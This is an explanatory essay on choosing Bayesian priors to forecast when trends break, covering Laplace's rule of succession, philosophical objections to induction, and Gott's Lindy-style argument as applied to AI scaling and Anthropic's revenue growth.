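# Choosing priors for forecasting when a trend will change, from Laplace's sunrise to AI scaling

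## What it means to put a prior on a break in a trend

Trend extrapolation forecasts by extending a curve fitted to past data. It works as long as the process behind the curve stays the same. When that process changes permanently, so that the quantity grows at a new rate or levels off, forecasters call the change a regime change, or a break. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under human direction, lists among the method's limitations that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

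Breaks in trends are fairly common. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) cites an earlier study that found signs of instability in most of a large set of macroeconomic series. A forecaster who extends a trend therefore also has to say how likely it is to break. Past data seldom settle that probability, so the forecaster has to rely partly on a prior, a probability chosen before the data come in.

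The AI company Anthropic had to make such a choice in early 2026. Its revenue was $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025, according to figures from its chief executive Dario Amodei in The Decoder, growing roughly tenfold a year. Building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, so the company had to commit to computing capacity based on revenue it did not yet have. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei extrapolated the trend to about $1 trillion but declined to act on it. If he bought computing on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Growth of five times a year instead of ten would also bankrupt it. He bought less and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to meet all the demand.

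Growth then rose above the curve. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got far more. The headline overstates the increase, since the quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* shows that 80-fold was an annualized rate, equivalent to roughly a tripling within the quarter. One quarter is too short to establish a lasting change, but the growth still left Anthropic short of computing capacity.

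### Prior, likelihood, posterior and hazard

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a hypothesis before taking the data into account. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability after taking the data into account. This has two consequences for forecasting breaks. If the data are equally probable under two hypotheses, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. And a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero, whatever the data.

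A past break is easier to date than a future one because there are observations on both sides of it. In *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break* (2022), the prior on the break's date can take almost any form, provided that it gives some weight to the true date. With a future break, all the observations come from before it. Unless they contain some sign of the coming break, they are equally probable whether the trend breaks next year or in ten years, so the data give no reason to favor either date.

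Forecasters often express the timing of a break as a hazard rate, which is the probability that a break occurs in the next period given that none has occurred yet. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) derives the hazard rate from a distribution over the interval between breaks. The hazard for a trend of age *t* is the probability that the interval is exactly *t* periods long, divided by the probability that it is at least *t* periods long. A constant hazard makes the process memoryless, so an old trend is as likely to break next year as a young one.

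### The forecast as a mixture

Once breaks are possible, the forecast is no longer a single curve. It is an average over what happens if the old trend survives and what happens if it does not, with probabilities as weights:

Forecast for *h* periods ahead = P(no break in *h* periods) × (forecast from the old trend) + the sum, over each period *j* from 1 to *h*, of P(break in period *j*) × (forecast if the break comes in period *j*)

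Suppose the hazard, the chance that the trend breaks in a given period if it hasn't broken already, is a constant *H*. In a forecast *h* periods ahead, the weight on the old trend is (1 − *H*)^*h*, which shrinks as *h* grows. The weight on a first break in period *j* is (1 − *H*)^(*j* − 1) × *H*. The forecaster needs one prior for when a break comes and another for what follows it.

Amodei's figures, combined with invented probabilities, illustrate the formula. Revenue starts at $10 billion and grows tenfold a year until the trend breaks, then fivefold a year. The trend has a 15% chance of breaking each year until it does. After two years there is a 72% chance that revenue is $1 trillion, a 13% chance that it is $500 billion (the break came in the second year) and a 15% chance that it is $250 billion (the break came in the first). The average is $824 billion, but none of the three outcomes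 is near it, and a buyer who committed that much would fall disastrously short in 28% of cases. When missing a threshold would be disastrous, the whole mixture matters more than its mean.

The invented example also allows only slower growth after a break, which is an easy mistake to make. It gives an acceleration to 80-fold a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence could raise. Amodei described his own planning range as running from very little growth up to tenfold, so it too stopped at the old trend.

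Pesaran and colleagues tested the approach on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They used monthly data from 1947 to 1997, in which their model found six breaks, and forecast the next sixty months. They modelled the timing of breaks with a prior on the probability that the current regime would last another month, and each month without a break raised that probability. They assumed that the parameters of every regime come from a common distribution, which they estimated from the regimes already seen. The mixture's root mean square error was 1.36 percentage points, against 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample without breaks and 2.00 for one that used only the latest five years. The difference was clearest in 2001 and 2002, after the rate had begun to fall sharply. Forecasts that ruled out new breaks did badly about two thirds of the time, while the mixture never did.

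This is one series forecast from one starting date, and the mixture's forecast was spread widely enough to be consistent with many outcomes. Still, a wide spread alone cannot explain its smaller average error. How the result depended on the priors deserves more attention. Pesaran and colleagues varied the prior on timing across a wide range of regime lengths, and their estimates barely changed. They had to be more careful with the prior on how much regimes differ, because setting it too tight forced all the regimes to look alike. Fifty years of monthly data had largely determined the estimate of how often breaks come. A forecaster with a short series that contains no break has no comparable evidence about how often breaks come or how much regimes differ.

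A break may already have happened without anyone noticing. Adams and MacKay deal with this by tracking the "run length", the time since the last break, as an unknown. Each new observation either extends the current run or starts a new one, the hazard sets the prior odds between the two, and the prediction averages over all possible run lengths. The procedure is largely automatic, but someone still has to choose the hazard. Adams and MacKay assumed an average of one break per 250 trading days for daily returns of the Dow Jones index between 1972 and 1975, and one per 1,000 weeks for British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962.

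### Why survival is evidence of durability

Suppose a trend has a known hazard of 15% a year. The chance that it survives three years is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%. If it does survive, the forecaster has learned nothing about the fourth year, when the hazard is still 15%.

Suppose the forecaster does not know the hazard and thinks it equally likely to be 5% or 25% a year. The average is still 15%, but the chance that the trend survives three years is now the average of 86% (0.95 cubed) and 42% (0.75 cubed), which is 64%. Three years without a break are about twice as likely under the low hazard as under the high one, so they raise the probability of the low hazard from 50% to 67% and lower the chance of a break in the fourth year to 11.6%.

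| Years without a break | Chance of surviving that long, hazard known to be 15% | Chance of surviving that long, hazard 5% or 25% | Probability that the hazard is 5%, given survival | Chance of a break in the next year, given survival (hazard 5% or 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 56% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 61% | 64% | 67% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% | 91% | 6.7% |

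In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) showed that uncertainty about an underlying hazard produces an expected hazard that falls with time. He was explaining why people discount the distant future less steeply than a constant risk would justify, but the same mathematics applies to breaks in a trend. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) illustrates the effect by averaging thirty survival curves, each with its own constant hazard. Each curve falls exponentially, but the average flattens out because the high-hazard cases drop out early and leave the low-hazard ones.

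How much a trend's survival should change a forecast depends on the forecaster's prior. Someone certain that the hazard is 15% would not revise that figure even if the trend lasted a century. The argument also assumes that each candidate hazard stays constant. A trend that uses up a fixed stock of something gets closer to its end every year, so its long record is no reason to expect it to continue. The whole calculation also depends on whether past regularity can justify any expectation about the future, which philosophers call the problem of induction.

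### Where the prior can come from

A non-informative prior follows from a formal rule meant to express ignorance. For example, *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) gives every possible break a probability of 0.5 when strong prior information is lacking. A semi-informative prior, a term from the researcher Tom Davidson, rests on common sense and broad comparison classes without a detailed model of the process. A forecaster who believed that comparable technologies keep a growth rate for about ten years would set the hazard near 10% a year. A structurally informed prior comes from knowledge of what drives or limits the process. If growth depends on a budget that will run out in five years, the hazard is low for four years and then very high.

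Ignorance about breaks is hard to express neutrally. If each of twenty possible break dates independently has a probability of 0.5, the expected number of breaks is ten, and the odds against having none are about a million to one. This prior does little harm when searching a long record for past breaks, because the data can outweigh it, but it would be absurd as a forecast for the next twenty years. Pesaran and colleagues' non-informative prior on timing has the same problem. On average, it puts the chance of a break in any given month at one half, which was harmless only because their series was long.

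*BLAST* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in streams of images, follows the usual advice to build any knowledge of how changes arise into the hazard, and otherwise to treat the hazard as constant. It is hard to judge whether that knowledge is good enough. A constant hazard spreads the probability of a break smoothly over the years and is seldom badly wrong about any one of them. A hazard that jumps in year five is far more useful if the budget runs out then, but misleading if someone finds more money.

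### What the AI curves measure

Two common measures of AI progress are the amounts of compute and data used to train a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten. FLOP is an amount of work and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is a speed. The size of a text dataset is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

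Two others measure outputs. One is the time horizon, from the evaluation organization METR, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in the minutes or hours a skilled human needs to do the work, regardless of how long the model takes. At a 50% success rate, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours.

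The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the gap between capability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The paper fits these values to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because different benchmarks have some models in common, the method can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and the published index uses a different scale from the paper's.

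What counts as a break depends on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely (R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Linear growth in the score therefore goes with a time horizon that grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. A break in an input also doesn't have to cause an equal break in the output. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms would keep capability rising at roughly half its recent pace, though they call this estimate highly uncertain.

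## The sunrise: predicting from past frequency, and the objections to it

In 1774, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published the best-known formal rule for predicting from an unbroken record. He later explained it without symbols in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, English translation 1902), using the example of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Philosophers and statisticians have argued over that example ever since, and most of their objections apply to any forecast that relies on a trend's past record.

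### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace starts with an urn that holds two balls, each of which may be white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again and gets white both times. Either both balls are white, which makes two white draws certain, or only one is, which gives them a probability of 1/4. Laplace gives the two hypotheses equal priors, so their posteriors are 4/5 and 1/5. The probability that a third draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

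The rule of succession extends this from two hypotheses to infinitely many. It assumes that an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening at every trial and that, given *p*, the trials are independent. It also assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally probable before the first trial.

Suppose the event then happens in *s* of *n* trials. For a given *p*, the probability of that particular sequence is p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s). Because the prior is uniform, the posterior for *p* is proportional to the same expression. The probability of success at the next trial is the average of *p* under this posterior:

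P(success at the next trial) = ∫ p^(s + 1) (1 − p)^(n − s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A standard result is that ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the ratio becomes

[(s + 1)! (n − s)! / (n + 2)!] ÷ [s! (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The result is the same as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the trials began. The probability is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 11/12 after ten successes out of ten. Tom Davidson generalizes the rule by changing those imaginary starting counts, and applies his version to the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

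### Five thousand years of sunrises

Laplace took recorded history to have begun 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, before his time. The sun had risen on every one, so the rule gives odds of 1,826,214 to one that it will rise again tomorrow. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt them.

Later writers often quoted the bet and left out the qualification. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, explains the qualification by tracing the example's history. The sunrise example goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that it would be ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise merely probable, even though only experience supports it. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, answered Hume by imagining a person just brought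 into the world, who can learn about the sun only by watching it. Price warned that his calculation assumed total ignorance of nature. Zabell concludes that Laplace, too, was measuring only the support that repetition provides.

According to Laplace, the rule is for a forecaster who knows only the number of successes and failures. His English follower Augustus De Morgan described its results as minimum probabilities, which other knowledge may raise.

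### Hume and the uniformity of nature

Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. We can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, so logic alone cannot rule it out. Nature's past uniformity cannot justify the expectation either, because every argument from experience already assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

Laplace makes the assumption when he gives every trial the same *p*. He knew this, and wrote that if the players change the coin at each throw, past throws shed no light on future ones. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad stated the assumption more explicitly in *On the Relation Between Induction and Probability* (1918). He analyzed draws of counters from a bag and listed his factual assumptions, one of which was that nothing except the draws themselves alters the bag's contents. He also pointed out that observations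 of some cases, even combined with a principle of uniformity, do not prove a general law about all cases, so the conclusion has to be a probability.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the most influential reply in the 1930s. He replaced the constant unknown chance with a judgement that he called exchangeability. A forecaster judges trials exchangeable if they would give the same results the same joint probability in any order. Laplace's rule has this property. It gives success, failure, success, success a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, or 1/20, and success, success, success, failure a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20.

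De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series of such trials exchangeable must assign probabilities as if each trial had the same unknown chance of success, with some prior over that chance. Under mild conditions on the prior, the posterior concentrates around the observed frequency as trials accumulate. The conditions exclude, for example, a forecaster who is certain that a coin is fair and so learns nothing from any number of tosses. To be consistent, then, a forecaster who regards past and future cases as exchangeable has to learn from past frequencies. Zabell calls this a profound achievement and one of the few times that a deep philosophical problem has yielded to direct attack.

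Whether de Finetti's result solves Hume's problem depends on what the problem is. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, describes the view of the philosopher Colin Howson, who took the problem to be to say which inductive inferences are sound, and held that the Bayesian logic of consistent reasoning does this. But a person who expects the sun to stop rising tomorrow, and so does not treat tomorrow as exchangeable with yesterday, is also consistent. De Finetti showed what follows from judging that the future is like the past, but the forecaster still has to make that judgement, and when forecasting a trend, people usually disagree about whether to make it.

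### Why a general law never gains probability

Broad also used a bag of counters to show a weakness in the uniform prior. The bag holds *N* counters, and the observer has no idea how many are white, so Broad treated each possible number, from 0 to *N*, as equally probable. If the observer draws *m* counters without putting any back, and all are white, the probability that the next is white is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). This is Laplace's answer, and it does not depend on *N*.

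The probability that every counter in the bag is white is a different matter. Before any draw it is 1/(N + 1), because there are N + 1 equally probable contents. The probability of drawing *m* white counters in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × m/(m + 1), which comes to 1/(m + 1). Dividing one by the other gives

P(all N are white, given that the first m are) = (m + 1) / (N + 1)

After drawing 100 counters, all white, from a bag of 1,000, the observer should be 99% confident that the next counter will be white but only 10% confident that the whole bag is white. A law of nature covers an enormous or infinite number of cases, and people have examined very few of them, so by this calculation its probability is close to zero. If the number of cases is infinite, the probability is exactly zero, no matter how many confirming cases people observe.

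Laplace's reasoning also gives too little confidence in long forecasts. Zabell calculates that it implies only a 56% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years. More generally, after *n* successes in a row, the chance that the next *n* + 1 trials all succeed is one half. Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, objected that nobody has so little confidence in a well-supported law.

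Some of the rule's defenders accepted the result. De Morgan held that no finite amount of experience makes it probable that the future will always match the past. This view is reasonable for most trends, though it may sound perverse when applied to planetary motion. Exponential growth in anything that takes up space or energy cannot continue forever, so the hypothesis that its growth rate will never change deserves a prior of about zero. Broad's result is an objection to the rule only where a law without exceptions is a serious possibility.

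### Putting a lump of probability on the law

Where such a law is a serious possibility, the remedy is to give it its own prior probability. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces this idea to papers that the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch wrote with Jeffreys between 1919 and 1923. For a finite population, Jeffreys set aside a portion 2*k* of the prior for the two extremes, in which all members have the property or none do (*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, 2008).

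The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a concrete version in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct it and correct a slip in his formula. Half the prior goes to the law, under which every trial succeeds. The other half goes to Laplace's uniform prior over *p*. The calculation then has three steps:

- If the law is true, *n* successes in a row were certain. If it is false, their probability was 1/(n + 1). The data therefore favor the law by a factor of n + 1, and its probability rises from 1/2 to (n + 1)/(n + 2).
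- If the law is true, the next trial is certain to succeed. If it is false, Laplace's rule applies and the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2).
- Weighting these by the posteriors gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) + 1/(n + 2) × (n + 1)/(n + 2), which leaves a chance of 1/(n + 2)² that the next trial fails.

After n successes, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1/(n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is 1 in 12 under Laplace's prior and 1 in 144 under Haldane's. The gap is wider over longer stretches. The chance that the next eleven trials all succeed is 1/2 under Laplace's prior and 23/24 under Haldane's.

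The law does not need half of the prior. If its prior is *q*, its posterior after *n* successes is q(n + 1)/(qn + 1), which gives these figures:

| Prior on the law | Posterior after 10 successes | After 100 | After 1,000 | Chance that the 1,001 trials after that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 91% | 95.5% |
| 50% (Haldane) | 92% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

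After a thousand observations, a forecaster who began at 1% and one who began at 50% nearly agree, but neither ever agrees with one who began at zero. Zabell likewise points out that Laplace's prior, by leaving out the lump of probability on the law, amounts to certainty that the law is false, even though it looks neutral.

The lump of prior probability on a generalization needs a source other than the observed instances. The economist Francis Edgeworth remarked that pure induction achieves nothing without one. The Goldbach conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and Wagenmakers and colleagues note that mathematicians have verified it for every even number up to 4 × 10^18. Its initial probability comes from the fact that exceptionless laws are common in mathematics. For the sunrise, the initial probability comes from what astronomers know about the Earth's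 rotation. Few growth curves have a comparable source.

### Goodman's grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations alone do not settle which pattern to extend. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue." But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first observed after that date will be blue, not green.

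The example is artificial, but forecasters face the same difficulty whenever they extend a curve. "Growth is exponential" and "growth is exponential until next year, then flat" fit the existing data equally well. Sober's *No Model, No Inference* shows in Bayesian terms that because both hypotheses imply the observations, the observations raise the probability of both, and only the priors can favor one over the other.

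Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to continued exponential growth, 3% to exponential growth that goes flat next year, and 37% to hypotheses that new data then refute. The first two rise to 95% and 5%, but their ratio is still twenty to one. It would stay the same after a century of further data, as long as the predicted flattening were still in the future.

Goodman argued that the forecaster can't dismiss the second hypothesis for mentioning a date, because whether it mentions one depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" using the date, as grue if observed before it and bleen otherwise.

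Jeffreys had already proposed a general way of ranking such hypotheses, which he called the simplicity postulate. It orders possible laws by complexity and gives simpler ones higher priors, with the priors shrinking fast enough to add up to one. A grue-like hypothesis, such as a trend that breaks in a particular year, then gets a lower prior than the unbroken trend, as long as people agree on what counts as simple. But the postulate does little to determine how much probability breaks in all years should have in total. A forecaster might give 50% to an unbroken trend and divide the other 50% equally among breaks in each of the next twenty years. A break next year then has a probability of 2.5%, one twentieth that of no break, but a break at some point in the twenty years is as probable as none.

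Sober looks for the answer in the process that produced the observations. People expect emeralds to share a color because they think emeralds share a microscopic structure and that this structure determines their color. He argues that without some such assumption, past cases do not even raise the probability of a prediction about the next one.

Sober illustrates this with an urn of a thousand balls, filled at random from a source that is half red and half green. Someone draws 250 balls and all are green. This makes it more probable that the whole urn is green, since only the other 750 balls could now be red. But the next ball is still equally likely to be red or green, because each ball's color was fixed by an independent random draw from the source. (Sober has the observer put each ball back, but the result holds exactly only if the balls stay out, since otherwise the same green ball can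 come up again.) An observer who did not know how the urn was filled would reasonably expect more green.

The same record therefore supports different predictions depending on how one thinks it was produced. This is the most useful reply to Goodman for a forecaster, because it turns a question about language into one that evidence can help answer. To compare "exponential" with "exponential until next year, then flat", the forecaster has to ask what drives the growth and whether anything is due to affect it next year. Sober concedes that the answer will rest on assumptions about the future that past data alone cannot justify.

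### The reference-class problem

Every forecast from a frequency also needs a reference class, the set of past cases in which to count successes. Any case belongs to many such sets, and the frequency of success differs among them. This is the reference-class problem, which the English logician John Venn raised in the nineteenth century.

Broad's discussion of crows shows how much can depend on the class. People have seen crows only in certain regions, so blackness may be a feature of crows in those regions, just as whiteness turned out to be a feature of swans outside Australia. No one has seen any future crows either. Broad compared this to a bag with a partition that the hand cannot get past.

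He calculated how much such a partition lowers the probability that all the counters are white. Suppose the bag holds 1,000 counters, only 500 are within reach, and 100 draws from those have all been white. If every counter had been within reach, the probability that the whole bag is white would be 101/1,001, or about 10%. With the partition it is at most 101/501 × 1/501, or 0.04%, because the draws give no information about the half that is out of reach.

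A common reply is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but narrow classes contain few cases. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a ten-year-old trend will last another five years. Of 100 broadly similar trends, 60 did, and so did both of the two that resemble it closely. Laplace's rule gives 61/102, or 60%, for the broad class and 3/4, or 75%, for the narrow one. The rule adds two imaginary observations to the real ones, so in the narrow class half of the evidence comes from the prior.

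A better reply is to estimate the classes jointly, as Pesaran and colleagues did with their interest-rate regimes, so that the estimate for a class with few observations also draws on data from the others. In de Finetti's terms, the forecaster treats cases as exchangeable within a class and the classes as exchangeable with one another.

This reduces the damage from a badly chosen class, but the forecaster still has to decide which cases to include in the comparison. That choice hardly matters if several defensible classes give 55%, 60% and 65%, but if they give 5% and 60%, the forecaster needs to know more about the case to estimate the probability.

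### Norton's material theory

John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any universal rule of induction exists. According to his material theory, facts about the subject justify each inductive inference, and a formal rule is valid only where such facts make it so. Laplace's rule works, for example, for a coin drawn at random from an urn that holds coins of every possible bias in equal proportions. Suppose the coin is tossed many times and lands heads each time. The facts about the urn justify both the uniform prior over the coin's bias and the assumption that the chance of heads stays the same from toss to toss, so the rule gives the right probability for the next toss.

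Successive sunrises are almost perfectly correlated because the Earth keeps rotating, so they are not independent trials. If a cosmic catastrophe stopped them, the failures would be correlated too. Someone estimating the risk that the sun won't rise tomorrow would learn more from the paths of large objects near the solar system than from the number of past sunrises, which would hardly matter.

Norton also considers people waking up in the morning, for which US mortality tables provide data. A 20-year-old man has woken up about 7,305 times and a 100-year-old woman about 36,525 times.

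| | Risk of not waking tomorrow, by Laplace's rule | Risk according to the mortality tables |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 20 | 1 in 7,307 | about 1 in 311,000 |
| Woman of 100 | 1 in 36,527 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Laplace's rule gives the woman a fifth of the man's risk, but her actual risk is about 300 times his. De Morgan was therefore wrong to call the rule's results minimum probabilities. Knowing the mechanism raises the probability of another sunrise far above what the rule gives, but lowers the probability that a centenarian will wake.

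Norton also objects to the idea that a uniform prior expresses ignorance. A uniform prior makes a chance below 0.99 ninety-nine times as probable as one above 0.99, and a person who knew nothing would have no grounds for saying so. Some statisticians replace the single prior with a set of priors. Norton points out that if the set includes every possible prior, the probability of the next success can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 however long the record is, so the forecaster learns nothing from it.

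Norton's view faces a regress. The facts that license an induction are themselves general, so they need inductive support, which needs further facts. Norton accepts this and tries to show how the inferences support one another across a whole body of knowledge. Broad was friendlier to probability than Norton is, but he reached a similar position. In *The Relation Between Induction and Probability*, Broad (1920) held that the laws of probability are not enough by themselves, and that induction also seems to need some proposition about nature.

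Another, more practical reply is that people often have to act before they know the relevant facts. Someone who must decide today whether to rely on a poorly understood trend will act on some probability, whether or not the facts justify one, and a simple rule at least makes the assumptions visible. This is a fair defense of Laplace's rule as a starting point, but it gives no reason to keep the rule once something like a mortality table is available.

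### Popper and Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper rejected induction altogether. He accepted that universal laws have a probability of zero, the result Broad had found damaging, and concluded that science does not aim at probable laws. In his view, scientists propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. A theory that has survived severe tests is worth keeping, but its survival does not make it probable.

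He also argued, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the future course of history by scientific means, at least in so far as it depends on new knowledge. History depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch has developed this into a distinction between prediction, which follows from a good explanation, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody yet can. On his view, extending a technological trend because it has held so far is prophecy, since the trend depends on ideas that people have not had yet.

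Popper's argument shows that a forecaster cannot state next decade's discoveries in advance, but not that their number or combined effect is unpredictable. An insurer can estimate how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones. Pesaran and colleagues allowed for future breaks in interest rates without saying what would cause them, and this improved their forecasts.

Deutsch could answer that death rates are stable for reasons that people understand, whereas nothing guarantees a stable rate of discovery. That is a strong argument against treating a long record as a guarantee. But it applies equally to a confident forecast that progress is about to stall, because that forecast also depends on knowing what people will fail to discover. The argument therefore supports wide uncertainty in both directions and does not favor the end of a trend over its continuation.

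### Why a break is a failure of exchangeability

Suppose a series grew in each of seven years and then shrank in each of the next three. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 8/12 that it will grow in the eleventh year. The answer would be the same if the three bad years were scattered through the decade, because the rule uses only the totals. Anyone who thinks a regime change is possible will treat the two records differently, because three bad years in a row at the end suggest that something has changed. Once the order of the results matters, the trials are no longer exchangeable, so de Finetti's argument for learning from the overall frequency does not apply.

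A forecaster can try to restore exchangeability by redefining each year's trial as whether the trend broke, rather than whether the series grew. The chance of a break is then another uncertain hazard rate. If that chance is the same every year and has a uniform prior, a trend that has lasted *n* years without a break has a 1/(n + 2) chance of breaking in the next. After ten years, that is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

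The figure depends slightly on the unit of time. Counting the same ten years as 120 months gives a 9.0% chance of a break within the next twelve months. A time-invariant version of the rule removes this discrepancy.

Redefining the trials means assuming that the hazard, rather than the growth rate, stays constant, which is often easier to believe. This assumption can still be false. If a trend is using up a fixed stock, its years are not exchangeable, because the hazard rises as the stock runs down, just as a person's risk of death rises in old age.

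## A trend's age as the only evidence: the Lindy argument about AI scaling

Sometimes a forecaster does not know what drives a trend or what might stop it, and can use only its age as evidence. In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander applied a rule for such cases to artificial intelligence in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The post is a reply to people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress on the grounds that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off.

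Alexander agrees that no growth lasts forever, but points out that this doesn't help predict when it will end. Forecasters have been too early in predicting that trends in birth rates, solar power and METR's time horizons would level off. He writes that the best guide is an understanding of the process. Epidemiologists, for example, can forecast when an epidemic will end from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. He argues that someone who regards AI as a black box should fall back on Lindy's law, which holds that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the "scaling era" of AI from 2019, which made it about seven years old when he wrote. He concludes that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, and that it has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

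### Where the 22% comes from

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the rule behind this figure in 1993, but he had thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), a critique of the rule, quotes his account. Gott reasoned that his visit came at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its remaining life is three times its age. At the end, three quarters is over, so its remaining life is a third of its age. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

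A Bayesian version of the argument makes its assumptions explicit. Let *T* be the trend's total duration and *a* its present age.

- The prior density for *T* is proportional to 1/T. This gives a duration of 1 to 10 years the same probability as one of 10 to 100 years. The prior is scale-invariant, meaning that it keeps the same form if the forecaster switches from years to days.
- The forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. For a given *T*, every age from 0 to *T* is then equally likely, so the likelihood of finding it at age *a* is 1/T if *T* is at least *a*, and zero otherwise.
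- Multiplying the two gives 1/T² for every duration of at least *a*. Rescaled to add up to one, the posterior density is a/T².

The chance that the trend lasts at least *t* more years is the area under this density beyond a + t:

P(at least *t* more years) = ∫ a/T² dT, from a + t to infinity = a / (a + t)

P(the trend ends within *t* years) = t / (a + t)

A trend that has lasted seven years has a 2/9, or 22%, probability of ending within the next two. The prior is improper because its total probability is infinite, but the posterior is an ordinary probability distribution.

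Alexander illustrates the rule with two geysers, whose signs give their last eruptions as 100,000 years ago and ten minutes ago. The formula puts the chance of an eruption in the next hour at about one in 877 million for the first and 60/70, or 86%, for the second. The rule's forecasts are very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 95% of the distribution for its remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

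### The median equals the age, but the mean is infinite

Setting *t* equal to *a* in the formula gives one half, so the trend's median remaining life is its present age, which is how Alexander puts it when he discusses the geysers. His phrase "on average" is wrong if it refers to the mean. The mean remaining life is the integral of a/(a + t) over all future *t*. Up to a limit *M*, this is a × ln(1 + M/a), which grows without bound as *M* increases. The mean is infinite because the probability of very long durations falls too slowly. With a cap, it is finite. For a seven-year-old trend, it is 19 years if every remaining life longer than a century counts as a century, and 35 years if the cap is a millennium.

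The difference matters because another version of Lindy's law concerns the mean. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who in 1982 took it from an anecdote about comedians' careers and the regulars at Lindy's Deli. Mandelbrot said that a person's future output will, on average, equal their output so far. Ord shows that the mean and median remaining duration cannot both always equal the age. Each version requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that something of age *a* survives to a total duration *T* falls as a power of *T*. That chance is *a*/*T* if the median equals the age and (*a*/*T*)² if the mean does.

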